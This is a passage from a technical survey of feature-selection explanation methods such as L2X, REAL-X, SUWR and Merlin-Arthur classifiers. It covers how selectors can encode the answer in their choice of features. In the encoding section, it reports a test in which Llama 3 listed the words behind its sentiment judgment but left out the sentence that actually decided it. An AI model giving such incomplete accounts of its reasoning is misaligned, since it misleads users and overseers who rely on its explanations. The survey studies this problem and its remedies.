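where R stands for all the features outside S. The measure is thus the uncertainty about the output that appears when S is removed from an otherwise complete input. L2X measures how much S tells us when nothing else is known.

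The change matters for switch features. Bit c alone has no mutual information with the label, but each of the three bits has a causal strength of 0.266 bits. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, removing either a or c lowers the expected output from 0.9 to 0.5, while removing b changes nothing. Bits a and c therefore tie for first place, and {a, c} is the best pair.

However, when the copied bit d is included, the formula gives both a and d zero, because either can replace the other. Panda and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch. This is a strong assumption, since a stroke of a handwritten digit usually crosses several patches.

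The implementation behaves differently from the formula. It estimates p(Y | X_R) by setting the features in S to zero and running the original network, without a separate predictor. Setting a to zero changes the output from 0.9 to 0.1, while setting d to zero changes nothing, so the method distinguishes a from its copy. But, as with other zero baselines, a feature whose value is already zero can never appear to matter.

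Training uses Gumbel-softmax, as in L2X, but the selector learns to keep the d − k features with which the network performs worst. The explanation is the k features it removes.

Panda and colleagues compared their method with L2X on three pairs of image classes. The table shows how often the original network classified an image the same way when given only the selected part, averaged over five training runs.

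| Images | Part selected | Causal selection | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 patches of 49 | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 8 patches of 49 | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| T-shirts and shoes | 4 patches of 49 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| T-shirts and shoes | 6 patches of 49 | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Birds and trucks | 20% of pixels | 60% | 51% |
| Birds and trucks | 40% of pixels | 78% | 66% |

On the first two pairs, most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The advantage is clearer for birds and trucks, where L2X with 20% of the pixels was close to guessing.

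They also measured how much higher the network's probability for the correct class was with the selected patches than with the same number of random patches. For four patches of a digit, the difference was 0.351 for causal selection and 0.318 for L2X. For 20% of the pixels in the bird and truck images, it was 0.078 for causal selection and −0.017 for L2X, so L2X's selections were no better than random patches. Both tests set the rest of the image to zero and run the original network. The causal selector is trained the same way, but L2X is trained with its own predictor. Some of the causal selector's advantage may therefore come from this match between training and testing rather than from the causal objective.

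## Can the choice of features give away the answer?

Selectors such as L2X and INVASE train together with a predictor, with the sole aim of predicting accurately from few features. A selector can achieve that without finding informative features, because its choice of features can itself signal the answer to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to keep a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image. The value of a single pixel isn't enough to tell ten digits apart. When the researchers gave the same pixels to a surrogate model trained on randomly masked images, its accuracy was 11.4%, about as good as guessing. In the same comparison, accuracy for INVASE, which kept more pixels, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

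L2X's selector reads the whole image, so it can classify the digit by itself. Suppose it keeps only the top left pixel for every 0, only the pixel next to it for every 1, and so on. These pixels may all be black background, but the predictor also receives the kept pixel's position and soon learns which digit each position stands for. The mask then passes the selector's classification to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding the prediction in the explanation.

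Ordinary tuning does not prevent it. They tried six limits for L2X, from 1 to 200 pixels, and chose the smallest that kept its accuracy within 5% of the full network's, which was one pixel. The problem affects medical images as well as digits. In recognising enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, L2X with ten patches had an accuracy of 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the surrogate. About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% is close to guessing.

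### Why training favours encoding

Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective itself can make encoding optimal. They considered selectors trained jointly with a predictor, under a penalty that grows with the number of features kept. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best possible selector never keeps more than one feature.

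The proof relies on the number of masks that keep exactly one feature. With d features, there are d such masks, enough for the selector to give each class its own. The predictor can then identify the class from the mask and never make a mistake. No other selector can lead to better predictions, and any selector that keeps more features incurs a higher penalty.

If the labels are noisy, the selector needs a different mask for each probability it transmits, rather than one for each class. There are 307,721 ways to keep at most two of 784 pixels, so choosing at most two pixels is enough to transmit a very precise prediction. In the three-bit example, a selector could keep nothing when the output is 0.9 and keep b when it is 0.1. The predictor would do as well as with all three bits, but the explanation for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 would be empty.

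Their other lemma concerns switch features, which are the features at a decision tree's branching points that determine which leaf an input reaches. Suppose such a tree generates the labels, and each leaf uses a different set of features to determine the label. If the selector keeps only the features used at the leaf, the predictor can still infer from the mask which leaf the input reached. Its predictions are as good as they would be with the switch features included, and the penalty is lower, so the best selector leaves out the switch features.

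In the example of patients with chest pain, such a selector would show the predictor only the relevant scan and leave out the troponin result. The predictor could infer that result from the kind of scan, but a doctor reading the explanations would not see that troponin played a part.

In practice, selectors often leave out the switch feature, but not always. On three synthetic datasets where the switch mattered for every input, Jethani and colleagues found that L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. They attribute INVASE's selection of the switch to imperfect training. L2X selects a fixed number of features and has no penalty on size, so leaving out the switch doesn't improve its objective when there is room to include it.

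Ellinson and colleagues proved a more general result that does not require each leaf to use different features. It applies whenever the label depends only on which of several ranges a feature's value falls in. They give the example of a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector can hide the temperature on all hot days and show it on all cold ones. The predictor learns that a missing temperature means a hot day, so its predictions stay perfect even though the explanations for hot days leave out the only feature that matters.

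This trick can hide the switch at least as often as its value falls in the most common range. That is half the time in the standard synthetic datasets, which have two equally likely ranges. Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE selected the switch for about 51% of inputs, and L2X for about 58%. INVASE found 83% to 90% of the relevant features in these datasets. When the researchers added the missing switch by hand, this rose to more than 99%, so almost everything INVASE missed was the switch. The theorem shows only that such a solution exists and has a lower loss than the intended one, so training may not find it, or may find one that hides the switch more often.

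### The gap in L2X's derivation

L2X is meant to choose features whose values are informative, but as its predictor learns to match the network's output for the full input, it can usually also infer which features were selected, because the others are replaced with zeros. The theory appears to guarantee that the chosen values are informative because the objective of Chen and colleagues uses p(y | x_S), which depends only on the values of the features in S.

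Consider all the inputs that look identical to the predictor after masking. They share the same values on S, but they are also inputs for which the selector chose S. The best prediction is the average of the network's outputs over this group, which is

p(y | x_S, S was selected).

For a fixed subset S, the distribution of y given x_S and the fact that S was selected is the same as p(y | x_S), because the selection adds no information. The two can differ when the choice of S depends on the rest of the input. L2X's lower bound on mutual information then no longer holds, since a predictor that uses information from the choice of S can score higher than the supposed maximum.

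Letting X_S stand for the positions of the selected features as well as their values would repair the derivation. But maximising the mutual information would then reward encoding, because a mask that gives away the label is highly informative about it.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this difference into a definition. Write E_S for the event that the selector chooses exactly the subset S. A selector encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

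p(y | x_S, E_S) ≠ p(y | x_S).

In words, the label still depends on whether the selector chose S when the values in S are already known.

Their main example has the same distribution as the three-bit example. Suppose a selector shows a if c = 1, and b if c = 0. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, it shows a = 1. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7. Someone who also knows how the selector works can infer from the choice of a that c = 1, and raise this to 0.9. When c = 0, knowing that a = 1 leaves the probability at 0.5.

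The table shows the average log loss, which is the cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so lower is better.

| Bit shown | How the predictor uses it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | Value and fact of selection | 0.325 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | Value alone | 0.441 |
| Always a | Value alone | 0.611 |
| Always c | Value alone | 0.693 |

A loss of 0.325 is the lowest possible even with all three bits, and the predictor can reach it using only one visible bit and the way the selector chose it. Hiding the bit's position would not prevent this, because the visible bit matches the label 90% of the time whether it is a or b. A predictor trained with this selector can therefore learn to output 0.9 whenever it sees a 1.

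The loss of 0.441 is also lower than the 0.611 for always showing a, even though the predictor gets no benefit from the encoded information. The loss is lower because the selector has used c to find the bit that agrees with the label more often. A score based on values alone can therefore still rate an encoding selector as better (see "How can a selection be scored when the right answer is unknown?").

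Puli and colleagues show that encoding requires two conditions. The visible values must not determine whether the selector would choose those features, and the label probabilities must differ between inputs where it would and inputs where it wouldn't. Our selector meets both conditions. When a = 1, the selector may or may not show a, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't.

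A selector that shows a and c when c = 1, and b and c when c = 0, does not encode. Its choice depends on c, but the explanation always includes c, so a reader can see why the selector chose a or b. A selector that chooses between a and b by coin toss also does not encode, because the toss is independent of the label.

Encoding can make explanations confusing even when the predictions are accurate. When a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, changing only c switches the explanation from "a = 1" to "b = 0" and lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1. A user who sees only the explanations cannot tell what changed, because neither a nor b did. The user may also conclude that c is irrelevant, since it never appears in the explanations.

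### Three kinds of encoding

Puli and colleagues describe three patterns from earlier research and show that their definition covers all of them.

**Position-based encoding** uses the location of a feature to give away the label, as L2X does with one pixel. In a medical example, a selector shows a patient's height if the patient probably has pneumonia, and hair colour if the patient probably has a cold. Neither feature helps with the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is shown.

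**Prediction-based encoding** is harder to notice because the visible value seems to support the prediction. The selector computes the prediction from the whole input, then shows the feature that most strongly suggests that prediction on its own. Suppose a film reviewer calls their day "terrible" and the film "not great". A selector could use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then show "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review in general but here describes the reviewer's day.

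In **marginal encoding**, an explanation shows the features that a switch feature makes relevant but leaves out the switch itself. Examples are the selector that shows a or b depending on c, but not c, and one that shows a scan without the troponin result. The features shown do affect the output, unlike a background pixel, so the explanation is incomplete rather than irrelevant.

Encoding can occur even without a selector trained together with a predictor. Some neural networks use attention weights to control how much each part of the input contributes, and people sometimes treat the largest weights as an explanation. Puli and colleagues constructed a small attention network that makes the best possible predictions, but where a third feature determines which of two others gets the highest weight. Selecting the feature with the highest weight is therefore marginal encoding.

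They also found encoding in explanations by Llama 3, an older language model from Meta. They wrote short reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", and the rest ended with a sentence that changed nothing. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its selection on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the final sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. The test used artificial reviews and only one model, but it shows that asking for a complete explanation isn't enough to get one.

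### Label leakage and feature leakage

In the same year, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, proposed a stricter standard. They distinguish two kinds of leakage:

- **Label leakage** occurs when knowing that the selector chose S changes the probabilities of the label, even though the values in S are already known. This is essentially the definition of encoding by Puli and colleagues.
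- **Feature leakage** occurs when knowing that the selector chose S changes the probabilities of the values of the unselected features.

They illustrate both with two independent fair bits whose sum is the label:

| First bit | Second bit | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First bit = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second bit = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second bit = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

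Each explanation matches only one input, so a predictor can recover the label and both bits with certainty, even though the selector shows only three of the eight values in the table. Without leakage, perfect prediction would require showing both bits for every input.

The two definitions of a good selector give different results when the hidden information is irrelevant. Suppose a fourth bit, unrelated to the label or the other bits, determines whether a selector shows a or b. The choice reveals the fourth bit, which is feature leakage, but it is not encoding because it reveals nothing about the label. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage defeats the purpose of leaving features out, and that it implies label leakage when features are correlated with labels. Neither point is a strong objection to revealing pure noise. The weaker requirement of Puli and colleagues seems to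 be enough for a user who only wants to know which values support the prediction.

Oosterhuis and colleagues also proved that a selector has no leakage of either kind if and only if its probability of choosing S depends only on the values of the features in S. If two inputs agree on those values, the selector must be equally likely to choose S for both. The proof uses the fact that statistical dependence is symmetric, so if hidden values affect the choice, the choice provides evidence about the hidden values, and vice versa.

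One pair of inputs is therefore enough to prove that a selector leaks. The inputs a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 have the same value of a, but our selector shows a only for the first.

In the three-bit example, this condition means that a selector that always shows exactly one bit must choose it without using the input. The probability of showing each bit may depend only on that bit's value, and the three probabilities must add up to 1. If we change a and leave b and c alone, the probabilities of showing b and c stay the same, so the probability of showing a must stay the same too. The same argument applies to changes in b or c.

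This holds whenever every combination of feature values can occur. L2X with k = 1 must then either use the same selection probabilities for every input or leak. In the three-bit example, the lowest log loss it can reach without leakage is 0.611. With two features, local selection is possible without leakage, because the selector can always show c and use c's value to choose between a and b.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a problem small enough that they could closely approximate, for each number of features, the lowest error a selector could reach without leakage. Each input had ten random bits in five pairs, and the label was the square of the number of pairs in which both bits were 1. They trained every method on all 1,024 possible inputs. Any method with a clearly lower error than this approximation had to be leaking.

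L2X, INVASE and TabNet, a network for tables that selects features as part of its own computation, all did better than this limit. TabNet predicted every label perfectly with only two features, although no two bits are enough to determine the label. The problem has only six possible labels and there are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten, so the mask can easily carry the answer. REAL-X also beat the limit, even though Jethani and colleagues had designed it to prevent encoding. (The reasons belong to the section "How can a selector be kept from encoding the answer?")

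### Correlations that the selector creates

When a selector picks out a few words of a text for a predictor, the other words can still influence the prediction by affecting which words the selector picks. This problem, called encoding, undermines the reason such explanations are considered trustworthy, which is that the predictor never sees the other words. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) shows how this can happen even when the dataset contains no misleading correlations.

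In one of their examples, a selector explained a positive rating for a beer's appearance by selecting a single full stop. Positive and negative reviews both contain full stops, so the presence of one in a review doesn't indicate the rating. But if the selector selects one only for positive reviews, a full stop in the selected text reliably indicates a positive rating. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the same mistake as in L2X's derivation, which is to confuse the probabilities given the selected words with the probabilities given that a particular selector chose them.

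Joint training can strengthen a correlation that starts by chance. If the selector happens to show full stops slightly more often for positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a weak positive sign. Showing full stops in positive reviews then lowers the selector's loss, so the selector does it more often and the predictor relies on them more. Earlier researchers had noticed that selectors and predictors sometimes converge on meaningless patterns in this way, and called it degeneration.

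Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from uninformative text. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each beer review in reasonably continuous pieces, and did not reward it for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these fragments correctly classified about 95% of the training reviews as positive or negative about the beer's aroma. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence of the rating.

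However, the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised accidental patterns in the training fragments rather than learned a code that the selector was using. The experiment therefore shows how a misleading correlation could begin, but not that a selector has turned it into a reliable signal. L2X's 96.0% accuracy with single pixels is stronger evidence of a selector doing this, because it was measured on images that neither the selector nor the predictor had seen in training.

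## How can a selector be kept from encoding the answer?

The selectors in L2X and INVASE encode the answer in their masks because they are trained together with the predictor, which learns to infer the label from the mask itself. The simplest remedy is to train the predictor on masks that carry no information about the label.

### REAL-X: training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues do this in REAL-X. Each training step works as follows:

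1. Pick an input x with label y, and toss a fair coin for every feature to get a random subset R.
2. Adjust the predictor q to increase log q(y | x_R).
3. Run the selector on x to get a probability for every feature, and draw a subset S.
4. Adjust the selector, but not the predictor, to increase log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|.

The feature subset R is independent of the input, so the best predictor outputs p(y | x_R), like a surrogate model trained on labels. A selector can no longer gain by keeping one particular background pixel for every image of a 7, because that pixel was kept equally often for every digit during the predictor's training. Training the predictor first and the selector afterwards gives similar results.

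Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X to check that the separate training made the difference. BASE-X optimises its selector in the same way but trains the predictor on the selector's own masks. The table compares the methods on handwritten digits, three synthetic datasets with a switch feature, and chest X-rays. "Surrogate" is the accuracy of an independent model trained on random masks, and "wrong" is the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant.

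| Method | Digits: own predictor | Digits: surrogate | Switch selected | Wrong | X-rays: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 2.6–10.7% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 25–35% | 1.1–1.6% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 38–47% | 1.1–3.1% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24–62% | 19.0–22.0% | 3.57 |

Two radiologists assigned the ranks. They looked at the four methods' selections for each of 50 X-rays in random order and judged which showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X came first almost every time, usually by marking the edges of the heart. The test was small and covered only one diagnosis, but REAL-X's lead was large.

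REAL-X selected somewhat more irrelevant features than INVASE, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. This requirement is hard to meet because there are 2^d possible masks, and the random ones look little like the final selections. For a digit of 784 pixels, nearly all random masks keep between 350 and 434 pixels, while a useful explanation keeps far fewer. Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions deteriorated quickly as they raised the penalty λ, and suspect this mismatch is the cause.

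Both predictors learned from random masks, so the fall from 93.8% to 86.7% on digits also needs explaining. The selector may have learned to exploit errors of the predictor it trained with.

### Hide&Seek: replacing the blank with a random draw

Ellinson and colleagues return to joint training but take away the blank that the predictor reads. Their method, Hide&Seek, gives each feature a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1 and blends the feature with a random draw:

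zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ,

where x̂ᵢ is the value of the same feature in a randomly chosen row of the data. If a patient's blood pressure is 150 and the draw is 120, a mask value of 0.9 gives 147 and a mask value of 0.1 gives 123. The predictor sees only z.

In the ice cream example, hiding the temperature on every hot day no longer works. With random draws, some of the hidden hot days look cold, and the predictor gets them wrong. The selector does better by showing the temperature.

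Blending also lets gradients pass from the predictor to the selector without REINFORCE. The loss is

E[ −log q(y | z) ] + (λₜ/d) Σ mᵢ, with λₜ = (t/T)² λ_max,

where t counts the passes through the training data and T is the total number. Halfway through training, the penalty has a quarter of its final weight. The networks can therefore learn to predict before they have to economise. Ellinson and colleagues call this annealing, and it matters a great deal. Across six synthetic datasets, the method found 97.7% of the relevant features with this schedule and 78.4% when the penalty grew in a straight line. After training, the features with mask values above 0.5 are the selection.

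On the three datasets with a switch feature, Hide&Seek and REAL-X selected the switch for a median of 100% of inputs over 20 runs, while INVASE and L2X selected it for little more than half. The methods differed more in speed. The times below are for training on 10,000 examples, then predicting and explaining another 10,000.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| L2X | 3 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 5 seconds |
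| REAL-X | 76 seconds |
| INVASE | 1 hour 19 minutes |

Only part of this is due to the smooth mask. Hide&Seek's networks had about 3,000 parameters, compared with 57,000 for REAL-X and 100,000 for INVASE. INVASE also made 10,000 passes through the data, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X each made 500.

Ellinson and colleagues also argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version of the method, where every mask value is 0 or 1 and the replacements are drawn from the distribution of the hidden features given the kept ones. They reason that z then has the same distribution as real inputs, so the predictor cannot distinguish replacements from original values.

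The argument works for a fixed subset, but a selector chooses its subset by looking at the input. Suppose it keeps bit a when a = 1 and hides it when a = 0. The blended bit is then 1 for three quarters of inputs instead of half, and whenever it is 0, the predictor can be sure that a = 0, even though the selector hid a. Ellinson and colleagues notice the same difficulty with knockoffs, a more elaborate replacement they tried, but they don't notice that it also affects their own guarantee.

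The working version departs further from the ideal by drawing each replacement independently, so a predictor that had learned how the features correlate could detect unlikely combinations. This did not seem to happen in practice. With correlations of up to 0.9 between all pairs of features, Hide&Seek still selected the switch for at least 99.4% of inputs, and using knockoffs, which preserve correlations better, gave no improvement.

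Partial masks are a bigger concern when features are binary. If bit c has a mask value of 0.4, the blend is 0 or 0.6 when c = 0, and 0.4 or 1 when c = 1. The predictor can always recover c from the blend, yet c counts as unselected. The synthetic tests could not reveal this problem because their switch was a continuous variable.

### What the selector still sees

REAL-X's predictor cannot decode the mask, but its selector still sees the whole input, so the features it shows can depend on the values it hides. In the three-bit example, suppose the penalty λ is 0.2 bits. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the best choice is a alone, because including c would add 0.2 bits to the penalty and reduce the prediction loss by only 0.168 bits. When c = 0, the best choice is b. This is the same encoding selector as in Puli and colleagues' work, but the predictor cannot decode its choices and therefore outputs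 0.7 instead of 0.9.

This probably explains how REAL-X beat the leakage-free limit in the tests of Oosterhuis and colleagues. Its predictor uses only the visible values, but its selector reads the whole input and can pick values that happen to indicate the right answer. Hide&Seek's selector also reads the whole input, so it could do the same.

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) calls an explanation robust if it does not depend on context that it then filters out. One way to check for this dependence is to run the explainer again on only what it kept. If the first explanation relied on something that was removed, the second will differ from it. The selector that shows a because c = 1 would fail this test, since its second input would contain only a and not the value of c.

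### SUWR: revealing features one round at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues rule out the dependence by limiting what the selector can see. Their method is called sequential unmasking without reversion, or SUWR, and explains an input as follows:

1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Run the selector on the features revealed so far. It returns a probability of stopping and a probability for each feature still hidden.
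3. Stop with the first probability. Otherwise, draw a feature, reveal it and go back to step 2. After T rounds, stop in any case.
4. Run the predictor on the revealed features.

SUWR has no leakage because a revealed feature stays revealed, so every decision on the way to a final subset S uses only values that are in S. The probability of ending with S therefore depends on those values alone, which is exactly the condition for having neither label leakage nor feature leakage. This guarantee comes from the procedure, so it holds however well the networks are trained, whereas REAL-X's guarantee depends on a predictor that has learned the right probabilities.

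In the three-bit example, the best procedure reveals c first. If c = 1, it then reveals a, and if c = 0, it reveals b. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, it reveals c and a, which is the ideal subset, and the output is 0.9.

The selector makes its first choice before seeing any of the input, so that choice must be the same for every input or random with the same probabilities. Bit c is the right first choice, although c alone carries no information about the label. A rule that always added the most informative single feature would start with a or b and need 2.5 bits on average to reach the same accuracy. SUWR can learn to start with c because it trains on whole sequences of selections. During training, it draws T rounds of selections, weights the loss after each round by the probability of stopping there, adds a penalty of λ for each revealed feature, and adjusts the selector using REINFORCE.

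The table lists what the best selector of each kind would show for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. Under joint training, the selector can show nothing when the output is 0.9 and show b when the output is 0.1.

| Penalty λ (bits) | Joint training | REAL-X | SUWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nothing | a and c | c, then a |
| 0.2 | Nothing | a | c, then a |
| 0.3 | Nothing | a | Nothing |
| 0.4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

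SUWR never shows feature a alone because, without leakage, a single feature provides only 0.119 bits of information, while c and its partner together provide 0.266 bits per feature.

A drawback of this restriction is that an explanation has to include every feature revealed to the selector, even one that turned out not to matter for this input. The selector also has to run once per round, which is slow for inputs with many features. For images, Oosterhuis and colleagues revealed patches of nine pixels at a time to reduce the number of rounds.

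They conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leakage-free selector as long as all combinations of feature values can occur. When some combinations cannot occur, there are a few selectors it cannot reproduce. For example, suppose exactly one of three bits is always 1. A selector that shows only the bit that is 1 leaks nothing, because a reader who sees it can infer that the other two are 0. SUWR cannot copy this selector, since it might reveal a 0 first and could not hide it again.

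On the ten-bit problem where L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all exceeded the limit, SUWR came close without exceeding it. On the synthetic datasets with a switch feature, SUWR selected the switch every time, usually in the first round, and found at least 97% of the relevant features. It also predicted better than the other methods. On the first of these datasets, it ranked a random input with label 1 above a random input with label 0 in 81.0% of cases, compared with 81.8% for a predictor given exactly the right features and 74.8% for REAL-X. Jethani and colleagues had reported 78.2% for REAL-X on data generated by the same rule. They also found that 10.7% of its selections were wrong, while Oosterhuis and colleagues found 41.9%. For SUWR, 20.0% were wrong, so its advantage over REAL-X in selecting the right features may depend on how well each was trained.

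Surprisingly, the method predicts better despite having less freedom. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives a selector more ways to overfit. A selector's code for the answer may work on the training data but fail on new data.

The order of the rounds is also informative. In one image of a 3, the first three patches could have come from a 3 or an 8. The fourth patch was blank, and the prediction became 3. When the researchers filled that patch with grey pixels, the prediction changed to 8.

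### Merlin-Arthur classifiers: adding an opponent

Another approach lets the selector see everything but makes it risky to encode the answer. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, took the idea from interactive proofs, in which a verifier must accept true claims and reject false ones. One selector, Merlin, tries to help the predictor, Arthur, while a second selector, Morgana, tries to mislead Arthur into naming the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which selector sent the features and may answer "don't know".

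Suppose the task is to tell boats from islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. If Arthur trusts this code, Morgana can show him the sky from a picture of a boat, and he will call it an island. Arthur therefore learns to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, so for a picture of a boat, Merlin has to show something that only boats have.

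The theory assumes that the input fully determines the label, so take the three-bit example without noise. If Merlin shows only the bit that c points to, Morgana can show the other one. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, she shows b = 0, and Arthur wrongly answers 0. She can do this whenever a and b differ. If Merlin also shows c, Arthur can insist on seeing either c and the bit it points to, or a and b when they are equal. Morgana then cannot fool him with any pair of bits.

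One can measure how well this works on test data. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each taken for the worse of the two classes. A low ε_c means good completeness, and a low ε_s means good soundness. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that together they limit how uninformative Merlin's features can be. The theorem concerns precision, which is the chance that another input with the same values on the selected features belongs to the same class. For two equally common classes,

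average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − r / (1 − ε_c + r), where r = κε_s/α.

If both error rates are 5% and κ = α = 1, the precision is at least 90%. High precision means that the values themselves are informative, regardless of how they were selected.

The weak points are κ and α. α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where she could use one of his features. If she searches poorly, soundness looks better than it is. κ describes an awkward kind of correlation, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with 14 pictures. One class has six pictures of a single fish, each a different one, and one picture with six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit and one with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing one gives Arthur no information about the class. Yet if Merlin and Arthur agree that fish means the first class and fruit the second, they fail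 on only two pictures, the only ones Morgana can exploit. In this example κ is 6, which, with error rates of 5%, lowers the guaranteed precision from 90% to 71%.

Nobody can currently check that κ is small for a real dataset. The only general upper limit on κ is the number of possible selections per input, which grows exponentially when any set of pixels is allowed. On pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always stayed above the bound computed with small constants. The bound was close for large masks but very loose for small ones.

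In a test on census data, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. When training ignored soundness, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur inferred sex from which feature was shown. When they required soundness, Merlin showed sex again despite the penalty. With a penalty almost three times as large, Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the classifier no longer discriminated. They had removed marital status and relationship from the data, whose values reveal sex directly. An opponent stops Merlin from creating a misleading correlation, but Merlin can still use one that is already in the data.

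### From pixels to concepts

Games between neural networks are hard to train on large images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses concepts instead of pixels in the game. For photographs, CLIP scores how well each phrase in a fixed vocabulary matches the picture. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies the picture from them.

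On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, this version was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the version that selects pixels. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the figures were 67.0% and 35.1%. Morgana fooled Arthur in at most 0.1% of cases on either dataset. Much of the gain in accuracy must come from CLIP, which had already been trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. A linear classifier on CLIP-based concepts, without the game, reached 75.4% on CIFAR-100 and 68.6% on ImageNet.

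Concepts are easier to read than scattered pixels, but leaving out a concept does not hide any part of the image, because CLIP computes every concept's score from the whole image.

Turan and colleagues extend the theorem to many classes by applying it to each class against all the others. It still depends on κ and α, which they say one cannot in general estimate from data. Precision is also hard to measure here, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP scores. Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for the method and report only completeness and soundness. Training three networks against one another also takes more computation and is less stable than training a linear classifier.

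## Which features are enough to guarantee the prediction?

The selectors described so far look for features that support good predictions on average over many inputs. A sufficient set meets a stricter standard for a single input. If the features in the set keep their values from that input, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take.

Let f(x) now stand for the class that the network predicts, and write z for any other input and R for the features outside S. In symbols, a subset S is sufficient if

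f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every z.

A contrastive set is one whose change can flip the prediction, so that

f(z_S, x_R) ≠ f(x) for some z.

Suppose the three-bit network predicts class 1 when its output is above 0.5. For the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, changing either a or c alone flips the class, but changing b alone does not. The sets {a} and {c} are therefore contrastive, and the prediction is guaranteed only when a and c both stay fixed.

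If S is not sufficient, some change to the features outside S flips the class, so those features form a contrastive set. Conversely, a sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set, because changing the features in a set it missed could flip the class. For a = b = c = 1, changing a flips the class, and so does changing b and c together, but changing b or c alone does not. A sufficient set therefore needs a and either b or c, which gives {a, b} and {a, c}. As *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes, each such set is a different way of justifying the same prediction.

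A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient set has fewer features. A minimal set is not always a smallest set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features. Fixing the second and third guarantees the class and neither is enough alone, so the pair is minimal. But the first feature is enough by itself, so the pair is not a smallest set. In the three-bit example, {a, c} is the only minimal sufficient set for a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, so it is also the smallest. For a = b = c = 1, both minimal sets are smallest sets.

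The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. In real inputs, the bit d is always a copy of a, though the network ignores d. Fixing c = 1 and d = 1 therefore determines the class for every real input, but {c, d} is not sufficient because the guarantee also covers inputs where a differs from d.

### Heuristic searches

Testing every combination of values is usually impossible, so the older methods try only some of them. Carter, Mueller and colleagues introduced Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) in *What Made You Do This?* (2019). The user sets a threshold, and a subset passes if the output stays above it when all the other features are blank. The search has two passes:

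1. Blank the features one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the output least, until none is left.
2. Restore them in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold.

In the three-bit example, suppose that blanking a bit averages the output over its two values, and that the threshold is 0.85. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the first pass blanks b, then c, then a. Restoring a gives an output of 0.7, and restoring c as well gives 0.9, which passes the threshold, so the result is {a, c}. The program can then blank these features permanently and look for another set among the rest. For an image of 784 pixels, the first pass runs the network about 308,000 times.

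Carter and colleagues later found, in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021), that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs stayed confident with 95% of the image blanked out, although people could not recognise anything in the remaining pixels. A set of features can therefore be enough for the network's prediction without making sense to a person.

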